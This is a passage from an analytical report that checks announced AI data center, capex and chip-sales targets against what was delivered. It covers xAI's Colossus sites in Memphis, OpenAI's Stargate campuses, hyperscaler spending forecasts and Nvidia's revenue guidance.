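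Delays to new fabs will matter more for AI from 2027. Memory is the most exposed, because SK Hynix had already sold all its 2026 output by October 2025. Micron expects the first wafers from its two new Idaho fabs in mid-2027 and late 2028. If Micron had started building in New York in 2024, as it first planned, that fab might also have been producing by then.

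## xAI's Colossus data centers in Memphis

xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, has very quickly built two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee: Colossus, which it opened in 2024, and the much larger Colossus 2. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now owns both. It rents all of Colossus and some of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a rival AI developer.

### 100,000 chips in 122 days

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering, says that xAI brought its first 100,000 H100 chips online in 122 days and that a 100-megawatt data center on bare ground usually takes about two years. Satellite images and permits roughly support the 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 chips to 2 September, 131 days later.

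xAI saved most of the time by not starting on bare ground. It took over a vacant Electrolux appliance factory, so it had a shell on the first day. It filled the building with standard liquid-cooled racks, each of which needed little from the room around it. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, this let xAI repeat one design instead of engineering a new hall, and power was what held the project back. Nvidia counted only 19 days between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training.

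The local utilities approved 150 MW for the site but delivered it in stages because xAI needed a new substation. Cleanview, which tracks data center power, found that mobile gas generators arrived about four months before the September switch-on, close to when construction began. At the peak, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines on the site, more than twice the 15 covered by its July 2025 permit. Environmental and civil-rights groups challenged the generators under the Clean Air Act. 3DTested's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported that the first phase got its full grid supply only when the substation connected in 2025. If xAI had finished construction before arranging power, the chips would have sat idle for months.

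xAI also said it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI dates that milestone to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. The company may have been counting installation and Epoch AI operation.

Accounts differ on Musk's target date for Colossus. The Information reported in May 2024 that he had told investors he wanted the supercomputer running by the fall of 2025. Measured against that date, the slip ratio is about 0.2, the best in this report, and New Space Economy also lists Colossus as early. gentic.news reports that Musk promised the cluster by late summer 2024, which would make it on time rather than early, but it quotes no statement. The investor date looks more reliable. It was also unusually cautious for Musk, since work on the site had already begun.

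In July 2024 Elon Musk said xAI aimed to start training that month, and on 22 July he announced that it had started on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 35 MW of power in mid-August, enough for about a quarter of those chips. xAI met its target for starting training, but the 100,000 chips Musk announced were the cluster's planned size.

### The gigawatt claim

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. It put the gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit. By late August it had about 200 MW of cooling, which had taken the builders of OpenAI's Texas site 15 months. SpaceX says the first 110,000 chips took 91 days. Epoch AI has them running by 19 October, 226 days after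 the purchase, so SpaceX must have started its clock well after xAI bought the building.

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational: "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world. Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips even in winter. It expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article.

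Musk did not say whether he meant IT power or facility power, so the table gives both. The IT figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), except November's, which comes from Epoch AI's latest count. The facility figures are the IT figures multiplied by 1.4, Epoch AI's default ratio.

| Date | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | 239 | 335 |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 | 686 |
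| 15 June 2026 | 946 | 1,324 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,744 |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 | 2,143 |

Epoch AI calculated its IT power figures up to June by multiplying SpaceX's own numbers for server power (210, 430 and 830 MW) by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. It used satellite images mainly for the dates. Epoch AI and Musk therefore agree on how much power each batch of chips draws but disagree about when the capacity arrived.

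| Measure | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| "1 GW" on 17 January: delivered fraction | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| "1 GW": slip | 5 to 10 months | 3 to 5 months |
| "1.5 GW in April": delivered fraction | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| "1.5 GW in April": slip | 10 months, if the projection holds | 2 to 7 months |
| "1.5 GW in April": slip ratio | 3.9, if the projection holds | 1.4 to 3.1 |

The first claim has no slip ratio because Musk was describing the present, so the announced lead is zero. The ranges are wide because Epoch AI published no new estimate between mid-June and November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 may not have been the first to reach a gigawatt of IT power, although it could have passed that mark unnoticed during the summer.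 The facility column also depends on the overhead. If the total power Colossus 2 needs is only 1.2 times its IT power, it had just reached 1.5 GW in late November.

Like Musk, Epoch AI was too early when it forecast in November 2025 that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. Its revised forecast of May was probably about right.

### What else Musk could have meant

He may well have based the gigawatt on a chip count. SpaceX's figures imply that a Blackwell chip and its share of the server draw about 2 kilowatts, so 550,000 of them would need 1.1 GW. But by SpaceX's count, xAI had brought two batches of 110,000 chips online, and the next phase would add at least 220,000. That makes at least 440,000, so 550,000 were probably not running, or even on site, in January.

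He could also have meant power under contract, though that fits poorly with the word "operational". Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI had 1,140 MW of turbines on order from one supplier, Solaris, in September 2025. About 240 MW of that was at the first Colossus, leaving about 900 MW for the second. Solaris did not expect to have more than 1.1 GW fully operating for xAI until the second quarter of 2027.

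The third reading combines the two sites. In its filing, months after Musk's post, SpaceX claimed "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" of compute power for Colossus and Colossus 2 together. In January the two sites had about 579 MW of IT power, or 811 MW of facility power, so the delivered fraction would be 0.58 by IT power or 0.81 by facility power.

It is also unclear when the second batch of chips started running. SpaceX says it came online in 64 days, following the first. If those days began in mid-October, the batch was running by late December, and Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power when Musk posted. Adding the first Colossus and converting to facility power gives about 1.16 GW, which would make him right. But this requires three generous assumptions, one of which conflicts with the images. On 13 January xAI had not quite finished the first of the large cooling arrays that Epoch AI associates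 with the second batch, and 350 MW of cooling could not have served 490 MW of chips at full power.

Musk still missed his April target. On 6 April the two sites together had about 830 MW of IT power, or 1.16 GW of facility power, roughly three-quarters of what he had promised for Colossus 2 alone.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A building full of AI chips produces too much for indoor equipment, so the owner puts rows of large fans on the roof or beside the walls, where a satellite can photograph them. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Then

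IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead exists because the fans also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. In August 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 *air-cooled chillers*, refrigeration units that blow heat into the air, at Colossus 2. They estimated the total at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each.

Epoch AI could check the model properly at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. It counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts of heat, which gives a capacity of 212 MW.

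The method can produce large errors. Depending on how fast the owner runs the fans, the same equipment can remove twice or half as much heat as the model predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, such as a chip count, they fell between 77% and 118% of it. That range somewhat understates the error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparison data. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first took the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. They were air-cooled condensers, which use no evaporating water and remove much less heat per fan. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the method doesn't work on them. An owner can also bring in mobile coolers between two satellite passes.

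An error of this kind is unlikely to explain the gap in January. A gigawatt of IT power would need nearly three times the 350 MW of cooling that Epoch AI estimated, which is outside the worst case. A gigawatt of facility power would need at least 714 MW, just over twice the estimate and barely outside the worst case. The chip counts in SpaceX's filing make such a large error even less likely. By June, the separate estimates were close together: about 850 MW from cooling, 900 MW from the turbines, and at least 830 MW of server power from the company's figures.

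### The larger targets

In December 2024, Memphis's chamber of commerce announced that xAI would expand Colossus to at least a million chips, without giving a date. The first site has about 230,000. Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 580,000 Blackwell chips, which brings the total to roughly 800,000. SpaceX will probably pass a million chips in 2027 or sooner. The two sites passed a million H100-equivalents by June.

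In July 2025 Musk set xAI a goal of 50 million H100-equivalents within five years. The Memphis sites now have about 1.75 million, or 3.5% of the goal, with more than three and a half years left. They had 276,000 when he set it, so capacity has grown more than sixfold in under a year and a half. To reach 50 million by July 2030, capacity would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year, which is slower than the pace so far. But each doubling needs twice as many chips and turbines as the last, and reaching the goal with today's Blackwell chips would take more than 40 GW of power.

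On SpaceX's first earnings call, in the summer of 2026, Musk talked of 10 GW in 2027, and the company has since raised this to about 13 GW. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) say they think this is possible. By November, they had found 3.6 GW under construction and more than 9 GW of sites in total, some at SpaceX's rocket base in Texas. They also report that one new building in Memphis took about five months and another in Southaven will take about four, so sites that SpaceX hasn't started could still open in 2027. But SpaceX would need every site they have identified to open on time to deliver 70% of its target. Power is also a problem, because they could trace only a little over 8 GW.

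Musk's latest promise, posted in early December 2026, has a much shorter deadline. TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* reported his claim that the IT power of Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days. That would mean adding 1,246 MW in about four weeks, to reach nearly 2.5 GW by early January. The fastest growth Epoch AI has measured at the site was 456 MW in the ten weeks to mid-June. However, several buildings may open almost together. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that Musk plans to open two more buildings in Southaven by the end of the year. He announced this plan after Epoch AI had projected 1,531 MW for February.

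In mid-2026 Colossus 2 still had no utility supply, according to Cleanview. On 29 November Musk said a high-voltage link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power company, would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) pointed out that TVA had confirmed neither the amount nor a date, and that its last documented approval was for an unspecified amount above 100 MW. Musk specified IT power this time, so the promise will be easier to check than the one he made in January.

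## OpenAI's Stargate program

Stargate is the main data center construction program of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its largest partners are the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI relies on other companies to build and own most of its data centers, whereas SpaceX owns its Memphis data centers and decides on its own how fast to build them.

The money Stargate's partners have pledged and the capacity they plan to build have grown much faster than the capacity that is running. Headlines about the project tend to treat the three as one.

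### Pledges and plans

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), it would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". This promise was very easy to keep because it only required the partners to start spending a fifth of the money at once.

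The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts. Eight months later OpenAI (2025) called it a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" and expected to secure all of it by the end of 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* described the original promise as securing 10 GW by 2029 and reported that the company had already passed that mark. "Securing" capacity means signing contracts for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* noted that OpenAI had signed for 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. OpenAI was well ahead of its 2029 date but seems to have missed its end-of-2025 forecast by one to four months.

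Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave much larger figures in the second half of 2025.

| Date of the statement | Capacity | Cost | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | None given | $500 billion | January 2029 |
| September 2025 | 17 GW | About $850 billion | None given |
| October 2025 | 30 GW | $1.4 trillion | About eight years |
| Reported December 2025 | 250 GW | None given | 2033 |
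| Reported April 2026 | None given | Up to $600 billion | 2030 |

The September figure comes from Newsio's *Sam Altman on OpenAI's $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025). It adds Stargate's nearly 7 GW of planned sites to the 10 GW that OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a day earlier under a letter of intent. In October Altman said OpenAI was committed to 30 GW and would eventually like to add a gigawatt every week, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. Adding a gigawatt a week would cost over $2 trillion a year at the price then, which was more than $40 billion a gigawatt. The Information reported that Altman hoped for 250 GW by 2033 and thought it unlikely he would get there. The only Stargate campus known to be running is about 1/200 that size.

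OpenAI has since scaled back its plans. *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the company planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing by 2030. The cut is smaller than it looks, because Altman had spread the $1.4 trillion over about eight years. OpenAI would still reach $1.4 trillion if it spent another $800 billion in the three years after 2030, though few investors would assume that it will.

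| Quantity | Promise | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 billion invested by January 2029 | About $31 billion of buildings and chips at Abilene, plus unpublished sums at unfinished sites |
| Capacity planned | 10 GW secured by 2029 | Over 10 GW by April 2026 |
| Capacity running | 1.2 GW at Abilene by mid-2026 | 0.9 GW confirmed, perhaps 1.2 GW |

Epoch AI estimates spending at $31 billion, which is 6% of the pledge, with 47% of the four years gone. Actual spending must be higher, since the partners are also paying for construction at several sites that the estimate excludes.

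### Abilene, building by building

Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The advertised 1.2 GW is power for the whole facility, of which 824 MW, or 103 MW per building, is for IT equipment. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, with due dates from building permits and other filings where they exist.

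| Building | Due | Running (estimated) | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 103 |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 206 |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 412 |
| 5 and 6 | mid-2026 | 10 September 2026 | 618 |
| 7 and 8 | mid-2026 | 1 November 2026 | 824 |

Epoch AI's dates put the first two buildings exactly on schedule, but its date for Building 2 comes from the filing itself. Satellite images show only that the building was unfinished on 26 September and looked complete by 15 January. Crusoe announced on 30 September that the first phase, meaning both buildings, was "live".

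Crusoe started Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the American sites, counted four buildings in operation. Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was running, the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch AI then halved its estimate, pushed the expected opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, and pushed that of the last two from July to November. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from the outside since March, so satellite images were not enough to tell whether they were operating.

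Buildings 3 and 4 may have come online after late May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release showing that they were not yet online in June. On 10 September, Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Buildings 3 and 4 were therefore two to five months late, and their slip ratio is between 1.2 and 1.5.

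Nobody has publicly confirmed that the last two buildings are running, and Magouyrk gave no date for them. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 started seven months later, in April. But Epoch AI later dated Building 3's start to 23 May, which means it needed about eight months. The same interval would put Building 8's start in late November.

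The Information reported in December 2025 that the full 1.2 GW was expected by mid-2026. Crusoe had given the same date in March 2025, when it began the last six buildings. If all eight buildings were running by November, the campus was four or five months late.

- Counted from March 2025, the slip ratio is about 1.3.
- Counted from December 2025, it is between 1.6 and 1.8, because the same delay is being compared with a much shorter lead.
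- The delivered fraction on 30 June was 0.5, or 0.25 if Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online.

A ratio of 1.3 is about the same as for CATL's German battery plant. Crusoe had never built a large data center before. The first two buildings took about a year of construction above ground, the fastest Cleanview has measured.

Part of the speed came from building a power plant on the site. The wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, and OpenAI did not want to wait. In 2024, Crusoe applied to Texas for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant and got it six days later. Crusoe bought 29 turbines of a type designed for aircraft, because the large ones that utilities use had waiting lists of up to seven years.

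Using gas plants was expensive and didn't always work. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but excluding chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building with a grid connection. The Information reported, according to Cleanview's summary, that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Amazon's grid-powered campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached a gigawatt before Abilene did.

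### The canceled expansion

In January 2025 Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison said the Abilene campus could grow to 20 buildings. The Texas grid operator could supply only eight without new transmission lines, which The Information expected to take several years. OpenAI still listed a possible 600 MW expansion near the campus in September 2025, and Epoch AI describes a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW.

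OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026 and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the neighboring 900 MW site, with Crusoe as the builder. If we score OpenAI's promises, the plan counts as abandoned. But dropping it should lower estimates of the world's computing power little or not at all, since Microsoft intends to build there anyway.

### The other American sites

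Epoch AI's April survey covers six more sites and found no computing capacity running at any of them. The capacities below are facility power and, with Abilene's, total about 9.6 GW.

| Site | Planned (GW) | Construction began | Projected completion | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 | Roofing on the first of ten buildings, April 2026 |
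| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2025 | Late 2028, disputed | Finished buildings without power, November 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 | Steel frame and roofing on the first building, March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Late 2028 | Foundations, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Foundations, March 2026 |
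| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Late 2025 | Unknown | Some cleared land, February 2026 |

Abilene took 29 months from the first land clearing to its estimated completion. Epoch AI's dates allow 33 to 39 months for the other large sites, which leaves some slack compared with Abilene's pace, even though a few of them are bigger. Port Washington and Saline Township will use the grid, so delays at their utilities could delay them too. At Shackelford County, the developer Vantage has ordered more than 670 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW.

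Vantage expected to hand over its first building in late 2026, and filings listed October 2026 for the handover of the first building in Milam County. After each handover, the tenant may need months more to install and test the chips in the finished building.

OpenAI was far more optimistic about the two sites it is developing with SoftBank. In September 2025 it wrote that Milam County and Lordstown "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months", or by March 2027. If Milam County is finished at the end of 2028, the capacity will arrive 21 months late, with a slip ratio of 2.2. OpenAI could say that "can" promised nothing, but few readers would have taken the word as a warning. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would build and operate the Milam County site, and that SB Energy's first facilities would enter service "starting in 2026".

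OpenAI also said Lordstown was on track to be operational in 2026. SoftBank had broken ground there, but Epoch AI saw no large data center going up in the February images, and the site is mainly a factory for servers and other equipment. The town has since banned future data centers. Lordstown will almost certainly miss its date, but at under 0.3 GW it is a small part of the total.

### The New Mexico campus

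Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County near the Mexican border, is Stargate's most troubled site. The developer STACK Infrastructure is constructing four very large buildings there, which Oracle will lease. On 10 June 2026, Oracle told investors to expect delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through permits and satellite images, moved their own forecast for first power to 2029 in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. If they are right, Oracle's guidance will be 18 to 30 months too early, with a slip ratio between 2.4 and 3.4.

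The two sides disagree about power. The campus needs 2.45 GW, and the developers planned to generate all of it on site from natural gas, which requires a state air permit and a new pipeline.

The developers of Stargate's New Mexico site split their gas turbines into two plants and applied for air permits that would limit each to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year counts as a major source, and its permit takes much longer. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environment Department calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026 it postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April and applied to use fuel cells instead, which make electricity from gas without burning it.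 Oracle expected them to emit about 37 tons a year.

The new application has also had problems. The state's Supreme Court paused the process until mid-September. In October Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) described state emails showing that independent modeling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Oracle then said it would try to cut emissions by more than 30%. Later that month Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the state's schedule unrealistic. On 5 November Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the developers had joined the state in asking for a later hearing, the first time they had wanted a delay. Their finished buildings still had no power.

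In September 2025 the pipeline company Transwestern agreed to supply the campus with gas by 15 August 2026 through a new line nearly 18 miles long. The line needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas lines and lines that connect to them. In January 2026 Transwestern applied under a fast procedure for routine projects, which stops if somebody objects and the company cannot resolve the objection within 30 days.

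In March the state refused to let the line cross its land. In April FERC staff objected because Transwestern lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. The 30-day period ended on 13 May, and two days later FERC opened a full review that required Transwestern to study routes avoiding state land. Transwestern said in sworn filings that no workable alternative existed.

In July the state's land commissioner blocked the pipeline a second time, citing minimal revenue and environmental concerns (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). By August the pipeline's date had moved to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In October Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*, reported that the state's attorney general considered FERC's environmental review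 inadequate. The state may not be able to stop the pipeline, because a company with a FERC certificate can take land by eminent domain, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this includes state-owned land.

*Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Oracle has considered trucking in the gas, as it has done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as piped gas. The contract was for 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units), and a large trailer holds roughly 500, so the whole campus would need about 800 truckloads a day. Trucks could therefore supply a first building but probably not all four, and the campus would still need an air permit.

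In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of *force majeure*, a contract clause that excuses a party affected by events outside its control. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, the notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date. Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule". That can be true of the 2028 date even if Oracle misses the 2027 date it gave investors.

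Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, last updated a week before the notice, still projects the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips there by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2029 for the first building may be too pessimistic, because it predates the new pipeline date and the trucking idea. The first half of 2027 looks too optimistic, because the state has not yet held its hearing. A year or more of this delay has nothing to do with construction. Crusoe got its permit in Texas in six days, so a forecaster who applied Abilene's pace to New Mexico would have missed the main risk.

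### The Pike County lease

The campus that OpenAI leased in Pike County, Ohio, in August 2026 is larger than any of these. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports a 20-year lease and expects construction to run through 2032. The 10 GW in the headline refers to new energy infrastructure for the site. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW of the roughly 8 GW of data centers. Only the 800 MW due in 2028 can be checked before 2030.

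### Sites abroad

OpenAI has also put the Stargate name on projects in other countries, and several have stalled. In 2025 it announced sites in Britain and Norway with the data center company Nscale. The plan for the Norwegian site was to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. *The Decoder* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had paused the British project because of high energy costs and dropped the Norwegian one.

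*OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* lists two larger plans from 2025, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in India, each for 1 GW. The partners in the Emirates promised to deliver the first 200 MW in 2026, so it is due by the end of this month.

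## Spending and capacity plans at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own much of the world's AI computing capacity. Each reports its capital spending (capex) every quarter and forecasts it for the year, so these forecasts are far easier to check against results than the pledges behind Stargate. Most of them have been too low.

### Capex forecasts

The table compares the first figure each company gave for a year with what it spent, in billions of dollars. It again uses the midpoint of each range. The 2026 rows use the latest forecast instead of actual spending because the year isn't over.

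| Company and year | First forecast | Actual or latest | Delivered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2024 | No figure | 53 | |
| Google 2025 | 75 | 91 | 1.22 |
| Google 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 1.11 |
| Amazon 2024 | No figure | 78 | |
| Amazon 2025 | about 105 | 128 | 1.22 |
| Amazon 2026 | 200 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 | 39 | 1.21 |
| Meta 2025 | 60–65 | 72 | 1.16 |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 | 1.12 |
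| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 80 | 88 | 1.10 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | under 140 | 145 | over 1.04 |
| Microsoft 2026 | 175 | 170 | 0.97 |

All six numerical forecasts for finished years were too low, and the median delivered fraction is about 1.2. Microsoft's rows are the least precise. Its $80 billion forecast covered only AI data centers and came halfway through the fiscal year. For the next year, it said only that spending growth would slow, which implied less than $140 billion. It spent more than $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

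The 2026 figures come mostly from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard of the four companies' spending. Meta's and Google's forecasts now look hard to reach. Meta had spent $86 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter, after spending $35 billion in the third. Google needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, after $51 billion. If Meta spent only $45 billion, it would miss its October range but still land near the top of its January one. Amazon may instead exceed its forecast. By Fitzgerald's count, it had spent roughly $180 billion by September, so it will pass $220 billion unless it cuts its spending by about half. That count includes some leases that Amazon's forecast leaves out.

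### Prices and leases

When a company spends more than it forecast, some of the excess may come from higher prices rather than more computers. Microsoft (2026) said on its April call that it would spend roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, including about $25 billion for higher component prices. It spent about $118 billion in 2025, so higher prices made up about a third of the planned increase.

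Google, Amazon and Meta have together raised their 2026 spending forecasts by about $55 billion since January, or 11%. If higher prices take up 13% of their budgets, as they do at Microsoft, the three companies are paying about $74 billion extra for the same hardware, more than the whole increase. They had probably allowed for some of this in January, but it is quite possible that they are buying little more hardware in 2026 than they first planned.

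More of the 2025 overshoot came from actual construction and equipment. When Google raised its forecast that July, it cited extra servers, earlier deliveries and faster construction. Meta cited both new data centers and more expensive hardware when it raised its own forecast in April. PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* reported that in October Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company's computing needs had grown well beyond what it expected a quarter earlier.

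Leases distort capex in the other direction. Accountants treat a *finance lease* like a purchase, so its full value counts as capex on the day the lease begins. They treat an *operating lease* like rent, so it never counts. The classification depends partly on how much of a building's life the lease covers. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) raised the life it assumes for its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole life and now covers 60% of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as rent. This accounting change alone cut its 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion. The table uses the lower figure.

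The capacity that never appears in capex is very large.

- Microsoft has signed $329.1 billion of leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centers, according to techstock01, in *Microsoft*.
- Google has $152 billion of such leases and similar obligations.
- Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that will cost $41 billion. It will rent them from 2029 and 2028. In January Meta also listed cloud computing rented from other companies among the costs behind its rising expenses.

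Leases can't explain why the companies spent more than they forecast. Payments on finance leases made up under 4% of Meta's capex in the first half of 2026, based on its July results (Meta (2026)). A forecaster who estimates capacity from capex will overestimate it when prices rise and underestimate it when companies lease. Adding up many companies' capex can also count the same chips twice, since Microsoft may record a finance lease on equipment that its supplier has already recorded as a purchase.

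### Nvidia's revenue forecasts

Nvidia sells chips to the other four companies and forecasts its revenue one quarter ahead, give or take 2%. Between February 2024 and January 2026 it beat the top of that range in all eight quarters.

| Quarter ending | Forecast ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.5% |
| July 2024 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 7.3% |
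| October 2024 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 7.9% |
| January 2025 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 4.9% |
| April 2025 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 2.5% |
| July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 3.9% |
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 5.6% |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 4.8% |

The median beat is about 5%. The smallest came in the quarter when the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, which cost it about $2.5 billion in sales. Nvidia also underestimated sales of its new Blackwell chips. In August 2024, after fixing a design flaw that had delayed them, it expected to sell "several billion dollars" of them in the quarter ending in January 2025, but it sold $11 billion.

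Nvidia's quarterly forecasts are easy to make because customers order chips months ahead. At the start of a quarter, the company mostly needs to know how many chips its suppliers can deliver.

In October 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a much longer forecast: $500 billion of orders for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, covering 2025 and 2026. The total left out the letter of intent with OpenAI. Nvidia's data center business took in about $194 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so it needed a little over $300 billion in the next one to reach that total. If the four big buyers meet their forecasts, they will spend over 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. If Nvidia's sales grow only that fast, it will pass $500 billion with some room to spare. In March 2026 Huang raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027.

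### Meta's chips and gigawatts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, also makes promises about physical things, which are harder to check.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that by the end of the year Meta would have about 350,000 H100 chips, and computing power equivalent to about 600,000 H100s including its other chips. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2023 and 224,000 in 2024, a total of 374,000, so the first forecast was probably right. Outsiders can't check the second because it depends on older chips that they can't count.

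In January 2025 he said Meta would bring about a gigawatt of computing online that year and finish it with more than 1.3 million AI chips. Meta does not seem to have published either total since. Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates show three new Meta sites running by the end of 2025:

- Temple, Texas, with 152 MW of IT power
- Eagle Mountain, Utah, with 133 MW
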